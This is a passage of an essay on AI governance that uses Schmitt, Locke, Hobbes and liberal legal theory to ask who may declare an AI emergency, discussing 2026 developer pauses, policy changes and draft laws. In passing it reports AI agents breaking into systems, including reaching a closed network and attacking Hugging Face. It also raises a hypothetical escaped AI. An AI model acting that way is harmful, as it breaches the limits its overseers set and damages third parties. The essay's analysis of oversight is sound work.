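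Four of the five pauses followed an incident, if Anthropic's July halt counts, and the August pause also responded to a test result. Only the November delay came without an incident. This weakens the claim that developers should decide because they see danger earliest. If they did, companies would probably have stopped before their agents broke into anything, but in the summer both companies stopped afterwards. A defender would reply that the September incident did little damage and that OpenAI reacted to it far more broadly than an outside authority probably would have. That may well be true, although nobody can show what a regulator would have done.

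The November delay is the only one that fits the argument well, but it is hard to confirm. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to security and alignment work and was moving more than 100 others. The article adds that Anthropic said it had fixed over 18,000 internal security issues. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making AI more capable. Smaller-scale research continued throughout, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

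A sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The post does accept that the company moved something. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic had told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The strongest outside check on this pause therefore came from securities law, which exists to protect shareholders and can show that a delay took place but not whether it made anyone safer.

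The embedded evaluators, independent assessors with employee-like access, could in principle do better. Anthropic had begun working with some by November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed the commitment but thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had delivered the full access the term implies, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

Chinese commentators quoted by Liu Xiaojie (2026) in Yicai's *Slamming on the Brakes* had raised the same problem in August. They asked what evidence would let anyone outside OpenAI confirm that it had met its own standard. One wondered whether "paused for safety" would become a standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. There is no sign that this happened at OpenAI, but an outsider could hardly tell a real safety pause from a failed run.

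### A pledge that its author can withdraw

Developers can make such pauses more dependable by writing down in advance when they will stop. Anthropic did this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which requires stronger safeguards as models become more capable. Early versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate.

Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

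A respectable argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops while a careless one is close behind, the careless one may reach the dangerous capabilities first. A promise that leads to this result is a bad one. Anthropic also changed its policy openly, which is better than keeping a pledge on paper and quietly ignoring it.

But a pledge to pause matters most when it is hardest to keep, which is when rivals are close. Amodei himself says they nearly always are. If a lead of a few months does not count as significant, the exemption covers the normal state of the industry. It also leaves Anthropic to judge whether the condition applies. Bodin's prince, who could set aside his promises in an emergency, was in much the same position. The parallel is loose, because Anthropic amended a policy ahead of time rather than suspending a law in a crisis. Still, in February the company claimed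 the freedom to carry on where its rule had required it to stop.

Nine months later Anthropic did delay a training run, although its rivals were no further behind, and this counts in its favour. But nobody could have predicted the delay from the policy, and nobody outside the company can say what it will do in January, when it will decide whether its progress on safety is good enough. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz replied that he saw no reason given to think the company would notice if this were true, or would then stop.

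OpenAI's "Critical" threshold has the same weakness. OpenAI wrote the framework, runs the tests that show whether a model has crossed the threshold, and can revise both.

### Rivals carry on

The main objection to pausing alone is that it does not stop other developers. The day after OpenAI announced its August halt, it faced reports that investors were disappointed with its growth compared with Anthropic's, and PYMNTS headlined a story *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. The unilateralist's curse works differently here than with pivotal acts, because the most optimistic developer sets the pace by continuing, and the others' caution only changes who is ahead.

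Even a company that pauses may not slow down much overall. A few weeks before the November announcement, METR reported after a review inside Anthropic that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports both this finding and the delay. Roughly, a company that works at double speed for 46 weeks of the year and stops for six makes as much progress as it used to make in 92 weeks. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, although the stock was also joining major indexes, which obliged some funds to buy it.

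Amodei's longest-standing answer is what he calls a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a good practice and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy it. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always take more interest in it afterwards. There was some evidence of copying in September 2026, when Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz objects that a company can lead this race only by staying near the front of the race to superintelligence, and that doing so encourages rivals to speed up.

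Others concluded that developers have to slow down together. Employees of AI companies made this case in a July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei's September essay used its phrase and linked to it. He proposed three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators so that others could verify its promises. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argued that companies should start on voluntary standards while legislation was still in progress.

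The first step addresses verification better than anything either company had done before. The second is harder. Amodei admitted that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Companies may need permission to agree to pause together, though any one of them may pause alone without it.

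The replies to his essay were friendly but did not amount to an agreement. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, endorsed the call but said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. The most dangerous work would then continue inside the companies, where the summer's incidents began. According to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that whoever wins AI wins. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

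By 30 November Amodei no longer claimed that voluntary steps could be enough. He said that one badly behaved developer could put the public at risk even if most behaved well, and he asked Congress for binding rules. He therefore defends Anthropic's own pause as a stopgap and an example to others.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and is willing to assume that Amodei's concern is sincere. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it, and that the company was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. A company in that position gains if everyone else slows down too, so its leaders are poorly placed to choose the speed for the whole industry.

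## The case that only the government may declare an emergency

Defenders of public authority accept much of what Amodei says about slow legislatures and agree that somebody must sometimes act before lawmakers can. But they think this must be the executive, the branch of government that enforces the laws and commands the police and the army. On this view, a company may warn of a danger and stop its own work, but it may not decide for everyone else that there is an emergency, or what they must accept to end it. Two of the best-known sources of this argument are the seventeenth-century English philosophers John Locke and Thomas Hobbes.

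### Locke on acting without a law

Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) is one of the founding works of constitutional government, yet it has a chapter defending a ruler's right to act outside the law. Locke calls this right prerogative and defines it as the power to act at one's own discretion for the public good where the law gives no direction, and sometimes even against the law.

Locke's reasons are practical. Lawmakers cannot foresee every accident. In some countries they are not always in session, and an assembly is usually too large and slow for urgent business. Rigid enforcement of a good law can also do harm. For example, the law forbids pulling down an innocent man's house, but doing so may stop a fire spreading from the house next door. Locke thinks the law should then give way to a more basic one, that as many members of society as possible should survive.

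Locke and Amodei both start from the slowness of legislatures, but Locke gives the discretion to someone who already holds public power, and only until the legislature can conveniently meet. The ruler holds this discretion on trust. People tolerate it while he uses it for their good, and if he uses it for his own ends, they can define and limit it by statute. Locke argues that such a statute takes nothing from the ruler, because nobody ever gave him a right to harm them.

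Very little of Locke's argument carries over to a company. The public never entrusted its safety to OpenAI or Anthropic, so it has no grant of power to take back. Locke also thought a ruler should have no interest separate from the good of the community, but a company normally has one, and its investors expect it to. His argument justifies discretion for the holder of a particular office, not for anyone who is capable and well-meaning.

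Locke's fire example supports the government's case less than it seems to, though, because he does not say who pulls down the house. He then discusses a man who breaks the law by "an action that may deserve reward and pardon", and says that the ruler should be able to pardon him. That man could easily be a neighbour. If so, Locke leaves some room for private people to act first in an emergency, with the ruler judging them afterwards. Even this reading does not support a developer planning a pivotal act, since a group that had shut down every other AI project in the world would not submit to a ruler's judgment.

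The fire example has another difficulty. Everybody in the street can see a fire, whereas officials would learn about an unreleased model mostly from its developer. The usual answer is that governments routinely rely on better-informed people, as when ministers make decisions on the advice of generals or epidemiologists. On this view, a developer that sees a danger should warn the government, but its knowledge does not entitle it to declare an emergency. This answer works if the government can demand the company's test results and has people who understand them.

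The Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip) raises a harder version of the objection. Its *Infrastructural Capture* argues that the American government increasingly performs core functions on private digital systems, and that those systems shape what it can know, decide and carry out. An official who checks a developer's claim with the developer's own model, on computers owned by one of its investors, is not very independent. The institute wants governments to run their core functions on publicly accountable systems, and to treat this as seriously as energy or defence. That would take years, and in the meantime a government with the right to declare an emergency may not be able to judge well whether one exists.

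Locke worried more about rulers who used discretion well, and he repeated the saying that the reigns of good princes have always been the most dangerous to their people's liberties. When a prince uses his prerogative wisely, people stop objecting and let it grow. A worse successor then treats those actions as precedents and claims the same power as his by right.

*The Captured Exception* applies this warning to the American government. It assumes for the sake of argument that the Commerce Secretary, whose letter led Anthropic to switch off two models, was responding to a real emergency. It then asks which firm will be next and who, apart from those involved in the decision, could inspect the reasons for it. To show how long emergencies can last, it cites a count by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. By autumn 2025 presidents had declared 77 national emergencies under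 the main economic emergency statute, and 46 were still in force. The oldest dated from November 1979, when Iranians took American diplomats hostage in Tehran.

Locke's warning applies to companies too. If a careful developer withholds a model for good reasons and everyone approves, a less careful one can later cite that decision when it withholds a model to hurt a competitor. Voters can ask a legislature to limit an official's discretion, but they have no comparable claim on a company that has broken no law.

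Locke argued that if the executive abuses its discretion and the legislature depends on the executive to summon it, there is no judge on earth between them. The people can only "appeal to heaven", which in the last resort meant taking up arms. He expected this to be rare, because it would happen only when a majority felt the abuse and had grown tired of it. Modern defenders of a strong executive rely on gentler checks. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, argued in 2010 that elections and public opinion restrain presidents more effectively than statutes do.

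### Power without protection

Hobbes gives a blunter reason for leaving emergency decisions to a single authority. In *Leviathan*, published in 1651 after years of civil war, he reasoned that people without a common power live in fear of one another, so they agree to obey a sovereign who will protect them. Schmitt condensed this into the formula *protego ergo obligo*, "I protect, therefore I oblige", and added that the duty to obey ends when the protection does.

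Hobbes rejected the Catholic doctrine of indirect power because it divides power and may lead to civil war. *The Political Theology of a Potestas Indirecta* (2013) explains that those who claim such a power say they represent God's law, to which the state's laws are subject. A pope who claimed it could tell English Catholics when they were allowed to stop obeying their king, without governing England himself.

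In his 1938 book on Hobbes, Schmitt extended the complaint to political parties, trade unions and other private associations. He thought they had used the freedoms of the liberal state to take over its parliament. Because they acted in the name of religion, culture, the economy or private life, they had the benefits of political power with none of its risks. The Worthy House's *The Leviathan in the State Theory of Thomas Hobbes*, a sympathetic blog review, quotes his objection that indirect power "demands obedience without being able to protect" and that those who hold it want to command without taking responsibility for political danger.

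Schmitt's book is uncomfortable to rely on because it blames Jewish thinkers, above all Spinoza, for the decline of the state. It also bends Hobbes to Schmitt's own purposes. Fischer (2010), in *Hobbes, Schmitt, and the paradox of religious liberality*, points out that Hobbes feared civil war and let people keep their private beliefs, while Schmitt resented any belief that the state could not reach. Hobbes also dreaded the state of exception, which Schmitt welcomed. Fischer's epigraph, from the philosopher Odo Marquard, reverses Schmitt's famous sentence: "Sensible is he who avoids the state of exception." These are reasons not to adopt Schmitt's remedy, even when using his description of irresponsible power today.

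Part of the description fits AI developers well. A company that releases a model only to selected users has power over outsiders, even if it calls this a product decision. A developer's mistakes also harm outsiders, as they harmed Hugging Face. If an escaped AI shut down a power grid, people would expect the government to restore order and would blame it if it failed, no matter who had trained the AI.

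The clearest cases of indirect power in technology are outside AI. In Stanford HAI's *The Tech Coup*, Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, describes companies attacking hackers in other countries to defend their clients, and Elon Musk deciding who in Ukraine should have access to Starlink, his satellite internet service. She argues that only states used to have such powers, and that companies now exercise them without checks and balances. Someone who can cut off communications in a country at war can influence the war without being accountable for its outcome.

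The word "obedience" fits developers much less well. The pope claimed he could release subjects from their duty to a king, but a developer that pauses its training doesn't ask anyone to obey it. Anthropic has even asked Congress for binding rules on itself and its rivals, whereas the churchmen Hobbes attacked did not seek such rules from kings.

Schmitt's description is also far too broad. Newspapers, universities and charities have influence and no duty to protect anybody, and a country that suppressed them on those grounds would be a dictatorship. The complaint is useful only if it is limited to private power over things the public's physical safety depends on. Withholding a model that can find dangerous software flaws may be a use of such power, but a pause is not, at least while rivals sell similar models. A pivotal act would go well beyond indirect power, because the group carrying it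 out would openly command everyone else.

Hobbes suggests a better way to divide these decisions than Schmitt does. Hobbes's sovereign decides for public purposes whether a miracle has happened, but each subject may privately believe it or not. Schmitt thought this small concession to private judgment eventually ruined the state. As a rule for AI developers it seems about right, provided that they may also act on their beliefs within their own companies. A company may conclude that its model is dangerous and stop work on it, while the government decides whether the danger is a public emergency in which other people must change what they do.

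### Elected leaders and company executives

American officials made a simpler argument in 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. *The battle for AI sovereignty* (2026), published by ECAEF, a free-market foundation in Liechtenstein, reports that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, denied that a private company could dictate the government's policies. "America's warfighters will never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech," he said. He also called his decision final, although Anthropic took it to court.

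There is a serious argument beneath Hegseth's political language. Decisions about war and security can kill people who had no say in them, so only people the public can dismiss should make them. Voters did not elect Hegseth, but they did elect the president he serves, and they can punish that president's party. They cannot remove the head of Anthropic, and cancelling a subscription is a poor substitute for a vote.

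Compact's *Big Tech's War on Democracy* makes the same argument against Amodei. It quotes him as saying "I think Congress needs to act here" but "Congress doesn't move fast". He reasoned that in the meantime Anthropic could be the "judge of what our models can do reliably" and of how the technology was getting ahead of the law. The article responds that companies act in their own interest, that public institutions represent the popular will, and that only states have the legitimacy to make laws.

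Compact is a little unfair to Amodei, who was asking Congress to act. But he does conflate technical and political questions. An engineer is well placed to judge what a model can do reliably, but whether the law has fallen behind, and what should happen until it catches up, are political questions. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine* describes the wider dispute as a contest between governments and developers over who sets the rules for access to the most capable models.

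The democratic argument has limits even on its own terms. A supplier that refuses a particular job is not making government policy, and its refusal comes close to a veto only if nobody else can supply the same thing. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon soon after Hegseth's announcement and accepted any lawful use. According to *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), by the Brussels research centre CERRE, a few mostly American firms appear to dominate the most capable models, but competition may disperse that power over time. The argument weakens as the number of capable suppliers grows. It has hardly any force against a company that stops training, since no electorate voted for the training.

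The argument also assumes that elections will continue to make leaders answerable. A government that meant to escape that control would want tools such as surveillance and weapons that need no human operator, the two uses that Anthropic refused. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and clerks, some of whom can refuse an order. Locke's appeal to heaven also depends on such refusals, because an uprising has little chance against forces that always obey. A government with obedient and very capable AI might need far fewer people, which would make abuse easier and resistance less likely to succeed.

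Supporters of public authority can fairly reply that if such uses are intolerable, the legislature should forbid them. A company's terms of service protect citizens only as long as its executives choose to keep them, and Anthropic has already dropped one important promise. But if the legislature has not acted, the company's refusal may be the only obstacle to these uses for now, so even someone who denies that a company has any authority over the state can be glad that it is able to refuse.

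### Proposals for a state-run project

If only the government may decide on emergencies, it seems odd to let private firms build the technology that might cause one. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the American government would start some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought that no start-up could handle superintelligence, that private companies could not keep it safe from Chinese spies, and that it needed a proper chain of command. He expected something more like the Pentagon's relationship with its large contractors than outright nationalisation. That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

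Congress did not set up a crash programme. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 paper on deterrence by sabotage, argued that one would provoke China and invite countermeasures. The Trump administration preferred to help private companies move faster, and the president's executive order of 2 June 2026 expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of models. In late 2026 private companies were still building the leading American models, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public.

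The government gained influence without a state-run project. CERRE concludes that federal policy now tries to assert state influence over the whole AI industry, mainly to beat China, and has moved closer to the Chinese approach. ECAEF thinks AI development will most likely stay private in name while the government controls it in practice, through its contracts and the threat of declaring a firm a security risk. Both organisations have reasons to be wary of state control, since CERRE's members include Amazon and Microsoft and ECAEF favours free markets. But their accounts are close to the contractor relationship that Aschenbrenner expected.

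CERRE's analysis also suggests why such a project would be a risky way to put the government in charge. While the state and the companies are separate, each can resist the other to some extent. If they merge or collude, they become a single centre of power. A president who controlled the most capable AI and had the sole power to declare an emergency would not have to persuade any company to help.

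## The case for binding everyone by rules made in advance

Liberals, in the older sense of the word, believe that law should limit everyone who holds power. A president who controlled the most capable AI and could declare emergencies alone would alarm any liberal constitutional lawyer, and so would an AI company's chief executive with the same freedom. Liberals accept that somebody must act quickly when an AI system gets out of control, but they want a legislature to decide beforehand who that is, what evidence that person needs, how long the powers last and who can overrule the decision.

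### What a good rule looks like

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller set out the usual standards in *The Morality of Law* (1964), through the story of a king called Rex who fails to make law in eight ways. Rex first decides every case separately, with no general rule. He then writes a code but keeps it secret, and later announces each year's rules after the year is over. His next attempts are unintelligible, contradict themselves, demand the impossible or change from day to day. At last he publishes a good code but ignores it in his judgments. Fuller's standards, the reverse of these failures, are that rules should be general, published, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and fairly stable, and that officials should follow them.

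The demand for review owes more to A. V. Dicey, the English jurist whose 1885 textbook popularised the phrase "the rule of law". Dicey held that the state may punish people only when the ordinary courts have found that they broke a law, and that a prime minister answers to those courts on the same terms as a constable. He accepted that ministers might have to break the law during an invasion or a riot, but Parliament would then have to judge what they had done and excuse it by passing a statute called an Act of Indemnity.

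Neither the government nor Anthropic did well by these standards in 2026. The Commerce Secretary's letter that led Anthropic to switch off two models dealt with only one company. War on the Rocks, a security-policy magazine, published a complaint that the government had no trusted, standard process for judging the security risks of AI models. The government relied instead on emergency export controls and private pressure, which were opaque and open to political influence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was more like law in some ways, because the company published it in advance and could obey it. But Anthropic could rewrite the policy, and did. The company also keeps a separate compliance document for California's disclosure law, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that companies will write one version for the authorities and another for themselves.

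Fuller's requirement that people be able to obey a rule also counts against some strict proposals. A statute that permitted only models their developers had proved safe would in effect ban all models, because nobody knows how to prove a model safe. A legislature that wants a ban should pass one openly.

### Separating the declaration from the action

Liberals can give Schmitt's two decisions to different people, as the Roman Republic did for about three centuries. When the Senate thought the city was in serious danger, it advised the consuls, the two heads of government elected each year, to appoint a dictator. One of them then named somebody, normally not himself, who had a particular task and at most six months to do it. Romans expected the dictator to resign earlier if he finished. A consul therefore had little to gain from exaggerating the danger.

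In the terms of Schmitt, who wrote a book on dictatorship in 1921, this kind of dictator was not a sovereign, because he acted on someone else's commission. The system depended on the officials who appointed him being free to refuse. Sulla's army controlled Rome by 82 BC, and he obtained the office without a time limit. Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

Bruce Ackerman, a professor at Yale Law School, designed a modern version after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The president could declare an emergency alone, but only for a week or two. A simple majority in Congress could then extend it for two or three months. Each later extension would last two months and require a larger majority, first 60 percent, then 70, then 80. At 80 percent, just over a fifth of legislators could end the emergency by voting against an extension. Frightened legislators tend to rally behind a government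 at first, so Ackerman raised the threshold over time so that emergency powers would lapse unless people outside the governing party still wanted them. South Africa's constitution has a milder rule, under which the first extension needs a majority and any further one needs 60 percent.

A statute could apply both ideas to AI by letting an independent evaluator declare an emergency while the company decides how to respond. Suppose Congress had passed one before 20 September 2026, when an OpenAI research model got limited access to the internet. The statute would list the events that count as emergencies, including a model reaching a network that its developer had closed to it. An evaluator working inside OpenAI would confirm this from the records and send a written finding to the company and a government agency. OpenAI would have to stop the affected work, but its engineers would choose the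 repairs, since they know the systems. The finding would expire after, say, two weeks. Renewing it would require agreement from a second evaluator, then the agency, and finally a court. OpenAI could appeal at any stage.

OpenAI stopped on its own, so the statute would have mattered more to how the pause ended than to how it began. After 11 days, OpenAI decided for itself that the repairs were good enough, and it told the public three weeks later. Under the statute, it could not have restarted that early unless the evaluator agreed.

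To fit a company, the Roman scheme needs one large change, which is a minimum response set by statute. Romans feared that an ambitious man would invent an emergency to gain power. A developer usually loses weeks of work in an emergency, so it is tempted to deny there is one or to do as little as possible about it. Setting a minimum response gives the evaluator some say over the action after all. The Roman fear would also apply to developers if declaring an emergency brought benefits, such as permission to agree with rivals to stop together.

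The evaluator's incentives may also distort its judgment. False alarms do it little harm, so it may declare an exception too readily, but if the company chooses and pays it, it may be afraid to declare one at all. An official with Sulla's soldiers in the street could not freely judge whether Rome needed a dictator, and an evaluator that the company can dismiss faces a milder form of the same pressure.

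Both leading developers had published governance plans by June 2026, and neither adopted quite this division. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a model's deployment, so the company keeps both decisions. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests, much as American regulators can ground an aircraft. The institute also warns that most of what OpenAI's plan needs, including the assessors and threshold definitions, does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

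### The two essays of 30 November

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published an outline of a federal law for companies at or near the frontier of AI. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the outline's five parts in detail.

1. **Risk assessment.** A developer would assess the risks before it began training a new frontier model and before its own staff used the model, as well as before release. It would have to publish serious incidents.
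2. **Testing and audits.** A government agency, or private testers it had licensed, would examine the models. If one posed an unacceptable risk to society, the agency could block its release, and also its training or use inside the company, under a defined procedure.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every company under the law would have to admit them, so that they could check how it applied its safety measures.
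4. **A waiting period.** A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The agency could extend the wait.
5. **Standards that rise with capability.** The agency could stop the training or use of a model that reached a given level of capability without matching safeguards.

The waiting period, the most unusual part, is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. Amodei also wants it to give researchers time to study a new model before it helps build its successor. According to UA.News, he would allow narrow exceptions for safety work and compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. For the fifth part, he considered a cap on the computing power companies use to make models more capable, but preferred capability thresholds set by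 the agency.

Amodei's blocking power would address one of Dicey's main concerns because it would work through a procedure rather than a minister's letter. It is weaker on clarity, because the agency can decide what "unacceptable risk" means until someone defines it. The power to extend the wait also needs a limit, or an agency could turn three months into a permanent ban by repeatedly renewing the wait. Ackerman's rising majorities might work here, so that each extension would need consent from more people outside the agency.

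A few hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is to limit how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence may become, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

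They would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, which they call their closest approximation to a model's IQ. A published number would be much clearer than "unacceptable risk", and Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a common measure. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques like step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from the company's internal code.

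A bigger gap is that Altman and Brockman name no one to check compliance and set no penalty for breaking the standards. They concede that interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment", which is close to Schmitt's point about rules, but they don't say whose judgment it will be. They say that "society must answer" how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but society needs a procedure for doing so. Altman himself called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The essay can fairly be read as a statement of what rules should achieve, which Congress or the companies could build on.

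### Private bodies under a government licence

A third design falls between a government agency and an agreement among companies. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed that the government license several private bodies to certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to join would be protected from tort liability (the duty to pay for harm they cause) when customers misused their models. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, so policymakers could see which approach worked instead of guessing at the start.

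Ball thinks a single central regulator would adapt too slowly, and he doubts that anybody could, or should, have absolute control over AI development. He aims for "a modicum of order". Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he distinguishes rules that set a process from rules that set a goal, and he compares his task to designing a constitution. The private bodies he proposes could also pass safety information between rivals, who might break competition law by sharing it directly.

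Certifiers that compete for customers have a reason to be lenient. Ball acknowledges this and includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. He disagrees with Amodei more sharply on liability, because Amodei thinks obeying AI regulations should never protect a company from paying for harm it carelessly caused. Ball offers companies that protection as a reason to join his voluntary scheme, whereas Amodei's rules would be mandatory, so he can leave liability to the courts.

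The events of 2026 support Amodei here. Ball's protection covers misuse by customers, but no customer told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so a developer would gain little by joining when it comes to such accidents. The threat of lawsuits also cannot deter a company from causing the disaster that worries Yudkowsky, because nobody would be left to sue. Ball's scheme looks better suited to fraud and ordinary cybercrime than to an emergency.

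### Can rules keep up?

All these schemes face the complaint that AI changes faster than law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a clause in a federal bill that would stop states from regulating for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Ball points out that many early proposals regulated any model above a certain threshold, but their drafters had not foreseen "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Many of the thresholds would have missed these models, even though they were plainly at the frontier. Developers also now update their models almost weekly, so it is hard to say which version a rule applies to.

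Laws in other fields can age just as badly. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American attempt to regulate home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. They add that governments find it difficult to change a system of regulation once they have committed to it. This is Schmitt's argument with better examples, since a capability threshold describes an emergency that its writer has not yet seen.

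The best reply is that a legislature can set the procedure in advance even if it cannot set the thresholds. A constitution can lay down how a country elects its president before anyone knows who will stand. A statute can likewise settle who tests the models, how long a block lasts and who hears the appeal, and let an agency revise the technical definitions. Anthropic's June plan works roughly this way. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that the plan would begin with developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The government would review those criteria at least annually and eventually replace the computing threshold with one based on capabilities. Ball's answer is to regulate companies rather than models, because a company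 outlasts any version of its product.

Winter and Bullock would start even earlier. They want governments to put institutions, access to information and flexible legal powers in place before anyone knows which restrictions are necessary. Recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, and a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. They would spend almost any amount of public money on these preparations, but they oppose strict rules for now. They would probably accept Amodei's embedded evaluators more readily than his power to block a model.

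The reply is partly convincing, but it only moves the discretion, because under Amodei's law an official would still decide that a particular model was too dangerous. Schmitt would call that official the sovereign. Liberals can answer that an official does not have the final word if they must publish reasons, their order expires and a court can overrule them. That answer is weakest when time is short, because a hearing next month would be too late to stop a swarm of agents that is already spreading. The statute must therefore let somebody act at once and justify it afterwards, as Ackerman would let a president do for the first week or two.

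### What had become law

By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of this, and American law on frontier AI consisted mainly of state disclosure statutes. Neither essay of 30 November was a bill. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described federal legislation as largely stalled but thought that could change in January, when Democrats would take control of both houses.

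In June, representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the pair's FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. This would bring the bill closer to Amodei's outline, since he wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas.

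*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it too would override state laws. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to go further and permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Casar wrote in response to Amodei (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). A ban has the advantage of being general and announced in advance, but it would be hard to write clearly, because somebody must define AI "too powerful for humans to control" before a company builds any.

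Anthropic had also been promoting its own bill, which leaked in October. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the bill seemed to set an enormously high bar for the executive to block a model, and seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous models. One of the company's main lobbyists promised revisions. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic in 2025 of regulatory capture, the practice of shaping regulation to suit oneself. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this, arguing that real capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, while the debate about AI is public. The bill is awkward for his argument, since the public saw it only because somebody leaked it. The draft doesn't show that Amodei's November outline was insincere, but it is a good reason to judge his law by its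 final wording.

Republican opposition in the White House was a further obstacle. Sriram Krishnan, President Trump's departing AI adviser, said in the summer that Trump would never set up a formal licensing regime, even though the administration was then using emergency powers to hold back the most advanced models. Asked whether a Democratic government might later use those powers as a precedent, he said he did not think about future governments. Mowshowitz, in *AI #176 Part 2*, objected that this left companies with an opaque process that depended on the whims of whoever held power. Democrats will have at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, enough to pass a bill in the House but short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto.

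## The case that developers are not deciding on any exception

Sceptics doubt that there is any exception to decide on, so they would not choose between the company, the president and Congress. They say that a company that pauses or withholds a model is dealing with its own property, that Schmitt's concept doesn't fit companies, and that ordinary methods can handle the dangers of AI. These claims are independent, so someone who expects AI to kill everyone can still insist that a developer may lawfully keep its models to itself.

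### A company may keep its own product

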